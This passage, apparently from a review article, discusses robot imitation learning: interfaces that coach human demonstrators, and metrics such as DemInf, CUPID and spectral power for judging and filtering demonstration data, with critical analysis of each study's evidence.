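The other two studies have only four people each, and results varied widely between people. On Hammer Placement, the four policies trained on unguided data had success rates from 4.0% to 38.0%. Guidance improved the success rates for three of the four people, in one case from 8.0% to 28.0%, but a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.14. These seem to be the same four people as in the filtering test, since their unguided success rates match exactly, so the two Hammer Placement results aren't independent.

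A bigger problem is that everyone in both studies worked without guidance first, so they had already had more practice by the time they saw the interface. Half of the participants should have started with guidance. The lengths of the food plating demonstrations suggest that practice doesn't fully explain the results. Practice usually makes people faster, but guided demonstrations were longer than unguided ones (278 steps against 264), which brought them closer to the base operator's slow style (307 steps).

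It's also unclear which part of the interface produced the gain. Guided participants watched five examples, saw live signals and had to repeat rejected attempts, but the study had no group that only watched the examples. If the examples account for most of the gain, the compatibility score matters much less than the paper suggests. In a survey afterwards, people rated the guided version slightly harder to understand and more demanding, by less than half a point on a five-point scale.

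A smaller test in the paper's appendix gives a less favorable result. The robot attempted Round Nut on its own, and people took over when it got stuck. Gandhi and colleagues report that guidance produced better policies for three of four operators, but the fourth operator's policy did ten points worse. Guided and unguided corrections had the same average, about 26%, well above the 15.7% for guided complete demonstrations. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but showing the robot what to do where it fails may matter more than matching the first operator's style.

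### Cereal first

The method treats the first operator's way of doing the task as correct. Gandhi and colleagues consider this its biggest assumption, and give the example of whether to pour the milk before or after the cereal. If the base demonstrations put the cereal in first, the interface will steer every later user to do the same, including people who want the milk first.

They say they chose tasks where this doesn't matter, since hardly anyone cares which way a gripper approaches a nut. They also reply that the interface at least lets people find out about the conflict. Someone who pours the milk first normally doesn't know that their demonstrations clash with the existing ones. Once they know, they can decide whether it's worth recording enough demonstrations to teach the robot their own way.

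This is a reasonable defense of the feedback, but not of the rejection rule. The interface as tested rejects any demonstration that differs too much, so someone who adds the milk first would learn of the conflict but be unable to contribute their demonstration. Gandhi and colleagues hope that future versions will let people with strong preferences override the default.

### Other things to steer people toward

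A system can also guide people toward motions the robot can physically perform, which avoids making one person's style the standard. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) had people demonstrate with a handheld gripper, which makes it easy to move faster than the robot can. Their system uses learned models of the robot to predict how closely it could follow each motion. The handle vibrates when the system predicts that the robot would follow poorly, and afterwards a screen shows the path with the difficult parts in a different color.

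Fifteen people tried it on two tasks, in groups of five that each got a different kind of feedback. Policies trained on demonstrations given with both vibration and the screen inserted a peg in 90% of trials, compared with 0% for policies trained on demonstrations without feedback. For tracing a circle, the success rates were 88% and 26.7%. Training in the feedback condition also excluded infeasible data, but this explains little of the gap, because without that step the policies still succeeded 88% of the time on both tasks. Everyone gave the demonstrations without feedback first, as in two of the studies by Gandhi and colleagues, so practice could have helped. But practice alone seems unlikely to teach people about a robot's speed limit when they aren't holding the robot.

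Consistency mattered here too. On the peg task, vibration alone produced the most feasible motions, but they varied more from one attempt to the next, and policies trained on them succeeded only 66% of the time.

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guides people toward the current policy's mistakes. A phone mounted on a handheld gripper shows the policy's planned path as a trail of virtual coins over the real scene. When the path looks wrong, the person records a correction, and the policy updates within minutes. On a block-sorting task, the policy scored 0.91 out of 1 with 50 corrections collected this way, compared with 0.88 with corrections made while a real robot ran the policy. Each correction took 56 seconds instead of 92. Four people in four places then each gave a shared policy 12 corrections. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.81 in one place and from 0.66 to 0.93 on average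 in the others, so mixing several people's data did no obvious harm.

*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) encourages people to vary their demonstrations, which seems like the opposite of what Gandhi and colleagues wanted. Before each recording, a headset shows a score from 0 to 100 for how much the current camera views and hand position differ from those already in the dataset. The person can then move the objects or start from somewhere else. With 200 demonstrations of sorting peppers into trays, the success rate was 10% without guidance and 50% with it. With 300 demonstrations of putting a cube in a box, it rose from 50% to 95%. The guidance added about four seconds per demonstration. Each policy was tested in only 20 trials. The guided datasets also included recordings that started partway through the task, so the novelty scores may not account for all of the improvement.

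The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues score the situation before the person acts, and the compatibility measure also gives the highest score to any action in an unfamiliar state. A person could follow both kinds of guidance by starting with the nut in a new place every time and always moving across, then down, to reach it.

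## Measuring the quality of demonstration data

Coaching people toward one style, or toward more variety, assumes that we know what makes data good. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, proposed a definition based on distribution shift, a policy's drift into unfamiliar states. A dataset is good if a policy trained on it stays in the states that the demonstrator visits:

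$$Q(D;\pi_E,A) = -D_f(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E})$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $A$ is the learning algorithm and $\pi_A$ is the policy $A$ learns from the dataset $D$. Each $\rho$ describes how much time a policy spends in each state, and $D_f$ measures the difference between these two distributions. The best possible score is 0, which means the robot spends the same share of its time in each state as the demonstrator.

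By this definition, the same recordings can be good for one algorithm and bad for another. This fits the RoboMimic results, where the "worse" operators' demonstrations hurt plain cloning but helped cloning with memory. However, the definition doesn't account for how well the demonstrator does the task. Data from someone who drops the nut in exactly the same way every time could count as perfect, so the definition only makes sense for demonstrations that succeed.

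### Early errors and noisy robots

Two properties determine quality in this account. Action divergence is how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the same state. Transition diversity is how much the next state varies when the robot takes the same action in the same state, for example because its motors are imprecise.

Belkhale and colleagues prove that action divergence limits how far the policy can drift. Over a task of $H$ steps,

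$$D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi_A}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_A(\cdot|s),\pi_E(\cdot|s))\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a 150-step task, a disagreement at the first step has a weight of 1 and the same disagreement at the last step has a weight of 1/150, because an early error has more time to carry the robot off course. The average is over states that the policy itself visits. Behavioral cloning only reduces errors in states that the demonstrator visited, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a small bound.

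Transition diversity can help by showing the policy more situations, but too much of it spreads the data thin. Suppose a new state counts as covered if some recorded state is within a distance $\epsilon$ of it in each of $d$ dimensions. With $N$ recorded next states and random noise of size $\sigma$, the chance of coverage is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\tfrac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)^{d}\right)^{N}$$

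With ten dimensions, 1,000 recorded states and $\epsilon = \sigma$, this is 77%. If the noise doubles, it falls to 0.3%.

The researchers tested these ideas with scripted demonstrators, adding noise either to the robot's movements or to the demonstrator's actions. On RoboMimic's Square task with 50 demonstrations, success rose from 40.0% with the least movement noise to 70.0% with four times as much, then fell to 30.0% with eight times as much. (All these policies faced the same mild noise when tested.)

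Noise in the demonstrator's actions also leads to more varied states, but it makes the actions less consistent. In a simple task of steering a point around an obstacle, policies trained on ten demonstrations succeeded 90% to 100% of the time with movement noise and 78% to 89% with action noise that produced the same variety of states. The Square results are less clear. At the noise level the researchers marked as comparable, movement noise was better with 50 demonstrations (70.0% against 57.7%). At half that level, action noise was better (61.3% against 42.3%), assuming the same conversion between the two kinds of noise applies.

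### The worst operators looked consistent

Next, Belkhale and colleagues measured human demonstrations from RoboMimic. To calculate action variance, they grouped recorded states that were close together and measured how much the actions varied within each group.

| | Proficient | Better | Okay | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per task | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square: success | 58% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
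| Square: action variance | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Square: average length (steps) | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Can: success | 96% | 56% | 40% | 22% |
| Can: action variance | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Can: average length (steps) | 115 | 140 | 180 | 300 |

On the Square task, the "worse" operators had the lowest action variance, though they should have had the highest if consistent actions make good data. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators' behavior varied a lot, since they grasped different parts of the nut instead of the handle. The researchers suspect that measuring variance at single moments misses this, because a small difference in approach can matter much later in the task.

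The groups of states may also be too small. Judging by the published figures, the average group on Square contains only about two to four state-action pairs. When an operator moves slowly, many of these pairs are probably successive moments of the same demonstration, in which the action hardly changes, so an operator could look consistent just by moving slowly.

Demonstration length predicted success better than variance did, and shorter demonstrations produced better policies on both tasks. Belkhale and colleagues consider length a crude measure, but it's a useful baseline for judging more complicated ones.

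### Actions that depend on the state

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced a score for individual demonstrations called DemInf. The work came from Google DeepMind and Stanford, with Sadigh as joint senior author. DemInf estimates the mutual information between states and actions, which is how much knowing the state tells you about the action:

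$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A|S)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action before you know the state, and $H(A|S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Take a robot that can only steer left or right:

| How the demonstrator steers | $H(A)$ | $H(A\mid S)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state always determines the direction, half left and half right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but with a mistake 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
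| By flipping a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A measure of consistency alone would give the last demonstrator the highest possible score, but mutual information gives 0 because a policy could copy that demonstrator without using any observations.

Robot datasets are usually too small for the neural networks that estimate mutual information in other fields. DemInf instead compresses the states and actions into short lists of numbers and compares each state-action pair with its nearest neighbors. It gives a pair a low score if many other pairs have similar states but different actions.

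A demonstration's score is the average of its moments' scores. Hejna and colleagues chose not to filter individual moments because some necessary ones are hard to predict. In good Square demonstrations, for example, the estimated information was lowest around the grasp, where exactly when the gripper closes varies, so deleting low-scoring moments could remove the grasp.

### Cubes, pens and candy

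The researchers first checked whether DemInf's scores agreed with human quality labels. On RoboMimic, it matched or beat the other automatic measures. They also recorded demonstrations of two tasks on a real Franka arm, putting a pen in a cup and putting a dish in a rack. Half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, such as drops and jerky motions. On the dish task, filtering the data with DemInf worked as well as filtering it with the human labels.

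RoboCrowd is a harder test because its demonstrations contain genuine mistakes. Novices used a two-armed robot to pick candy out of bins, and experts rated their demonstrations from 0 to 3. The three datasets contain 40 to 100 demonstrations each, half of them by experts. DemInf was the most consistent at removing low-rated demonstrations.

Policies trained on the filtered data were mostly better too. On RoboMimic's can task, filtering raised success by more than 10% compared with training on the full dataset. On Square, DemInf was the only measure tested whose filtered data produced better policies than the full dataset. On two RoboCrowd tasks, policies trained on the half of the data that DemInf rated highest scored higher than policies trained on all of it, though the researchers ran only ten trials per policy.

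Putting the pen in the cup was an exception, because training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the best 30. Training on those 30 still worked much better than training on a random 30, so the scores were informative. Hejna and colleagues think the network needed more data to learn to interpret images in this harder task, even if half of that data was poor.

DemInf can also overrate demonstrations that contain pauses. If an operator stops for a few seconds in the same place, the actions are highly predictable, which can raise the demonstration's average score. Hejna and colleagues recommend first removing pauses and checking that every demonstration completes the task.

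### Compatibility without a base operator

Hejna and colleagues also tested the compatibility measure from the 2022 work on guiding operators. It did well on the Franka tasks, probably because the deliberately bad demonstrations were erratic and easy to spot. On RoboCrowd, the older measures often did only slightly better than random selection.

Hejna and colleagues used the measure differently from its designers. They had no single operator to provide a base policy, so they trained a policy on the whole mixed dataset and scored each demonstration against that. As in the pillar example, such a policy may already have averaged conflicting styles. The result is a reason not to use compatibility to clean up a mixed dataset, but it is only weak evidence about whether the live feedback works.

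### When better-looking data train a worse policy

Another Stanford group doubts that any general measure of quality can work. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report in *CUPID* that intuitive quality measures sometimes do worse than choosing demonstrations at random. Their method instead estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures.

The researchers train a policy on all the data, run it 25 to 100 times, and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

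$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

The inner term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ had slightly more weight in training. Even a skillful-looking demonstration gets a low score if it made the policy more likely to take the actions in failed runs.

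On RoboMimic, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the highest human ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. The difference was clearest when a real robot had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. Of 120 demonstrations, 80 slid the bin and 40 picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on data that CUPID filtered or selected succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf gave the pick-up demonstrations low scores because they varied more, and policies trained on its choices kept sliding the bin.

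This comparison is a bit unfair to DemInf, which only uses the recordings and so couldn't have detected the change in the bin, while CUPID had 25 attempts with the altered bin to learn from. But it shows that the more predictable strategy isn't always better.

A second task gave a similar result without any hidden change. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy learned to use the background as a cue and often knocked off the upper book. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing horizontal pulls with a white background. DemInf favored those pulls because they were more uniform, and hardly improved the policy.

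Quality measures did help when the problem was clumsiness. In a rope-tying task where the poor demonstrations had uneven motion and retries, CUPID worked better combined with a quality score than alone. The type of defect thus explains much of the disagreement between the two groups, because favoring predictable demonstrations removes fumbling but also removes useful strategies that are more variable.

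The quality of a demonstration may also depend on the learning algorithm, in which case two conflicting results on the Square task could both be right. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made their policies worse, whereas Hejna and colleagues improved theirs by filtering the data. Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one and can represent several different actions for the same situation. Hejna and colleagues used simpler networks on this task.

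Running a half-trained robot dozens of times can be slow or unsafe. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much each demonstration reduces the prediction error on a few good demonstrations set aside for validation. On a RoboMimic dataset where half of the demonstrations were failures, their method used ten successful ones for validation and outperformed similarity-based data selection methods by up to 23.2%. But Mandlekar and colleagues found that low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a policy succeeds.

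### A smoothness score that may measure length

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, argue that a much simpler measure is enough. They break the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, add up the power at all frequencies, and discard the demonstrations with the highest totals. They reason that inexperienced people make jerky corrections, which add high-frequency power.

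They compared this with DemInf and CUPID on RoboMimic and on Layman2, a dataset of 15 non-experts demonstrating the same two tasks. The table shows average success over eight combinations of dataset, task and input type, after each method discarded half of the data.

| Filtering method | Average success | Time to rank one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | |
| Human quality labels | 72% | |
| DemInf | 71% | 300 minutes |
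| CUPID | 53% | 360 minutes |
| Spectral power | 74% | 10 seconds |

Five older adults at a retirement facility also taught a robot arm to open a microwave. The average success rate was 15% with all of their demonstrations, 27% after DemInf's filtering and 38% after filtering by spectral power. For one of the five, DemInf's selection did better (35% against 15%). Each policy had only 20 trials, so these differences are rough.

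The results are impressive, but the formula in the paper doesn't measure smoothness. A standard identity, Parseval's theorem, says that the power summed over all frequencies depends only on the squared positions:

$$\sum_{\Omega}|X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x(t)|^2$$

Here $x(t)$ is the hand's position at step $t$, $X(\Omega)$ is its frequency component and $T$ is the number of steps. Shuffling the steps of a demonstration into a random order would make the motion extremely jerky but wouldn't change the score. If the hand's average squared distance from the origin is similar across demonstrations, the score grows with the square of a demonstration's length. The researchers may therefore have mostly been discarding long demonstrations, unless their code does something the paper leaves out, such as ignoring the low frequencies.

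That could still work well, since length also correlated with success in the measurements by Belkhale and colleagues. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with the distance the hand travels and with jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), but not with the number of steps.

Sojib and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Agia and colleagues, who found that CUPID did as well as DemInf or better on RoboMimic. Sojib and colleagues found that CUPID did worse than no filtering on average. Differences between tasks can't fully explain this, because both groups trained diffusion policies on the Square data. Each group ran its competitors' methods itself, so differences in setup may be responsible.

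### Smooth failures

A month after the case for spectral power, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) reported that a smoothness score could do harm. Bedi built a simple simulated pick-and-place task and corrupted 40% of the demonstrations. In one version, the defects were shaky actions, tremors, detours and early endings. In the other, the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it.

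The table shows how well four of his seven scores detected the defects. Each detection figure is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one. A figure of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower one means the score tends to rank defective demonstrations above clean ones.

| Score | Detection, shaky or cut short | Detection, early release | Policy success after filtering early releases |
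|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Distance to similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No filtering | | | 36.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | | | 62.7% |

Scores that used only the actions didn't detect the early releases, and good detection didn't guarantee a good policy. Agreement with the average path detected most of the dropped objects but raised success by only about a point. Filtering by smoothness did worse than no filtering, but Bedi says this difference could be chance because there were only three training runs per score.

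The defects in Bedi's data explain most of the apparent conflict with Sojib and colleagues. Opening a gripper at the wrong moment doesn't make the arm's path any less smooth, and Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that their score could miss smooth failures. The scores also differ, since Bedi measured the smoothness of the commanded motion while Sojib and colleagues used the hand's recorded position. Bedi's demonstrations with dropped objects all failed, so checking whether each demonstration succeeded would have caught them. He didn't test DemInf or CUPID.

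### Detours that help and detours that don't

Policies copy some flaws in demonstrations more than others. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), a study on the robot maker AgiBot's website, draws on a collection of more than 200,000 hours of robot data. Its experiments on quality are much smaller. The two described here that varied the training mix used 100 demonstrations per policy.

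In one experiment, the team replaced up to 80% of the clean block-moving demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. The policy's path lengthened by about 90% as much as the demonstrators' did, but its jerk rose by only 45% as much. The robot still moved the blocks, but took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3. This suggests that filters should target wasted movement more than roughness, because the policy already smooths out some of the roughness.

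In another experiment, the team altered the recorded joint angles to imitate badly calibrated robots. With 75 altered demonstrations and 25 correct ones, the policy succeeded 66.7% of the time, about the same as with only correct demonstrations (63.3%). When the team replaced the remaining 25 correct demonstrations with altered ones, success fell to 26.7%. Whether a flawed demonstration does harm can therefore depend on the rest of the dataset, and no score for a single demonstration fully captures this dependence.

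Every demonstration in a dataset may lack information the policy needs. The team placed a block outside the robot's view and had operators pick it up with the nearer arm. When the operators already knew where the block was, the trained policy chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. DemInf should in principle give the first kind of demonstration low scores, because the recorded state doesn't predict the action, but deleting some of them wouldn't supply the missing information. A filter that favors short, direct demonstrations could easily discard the ones where the robot stops to look.
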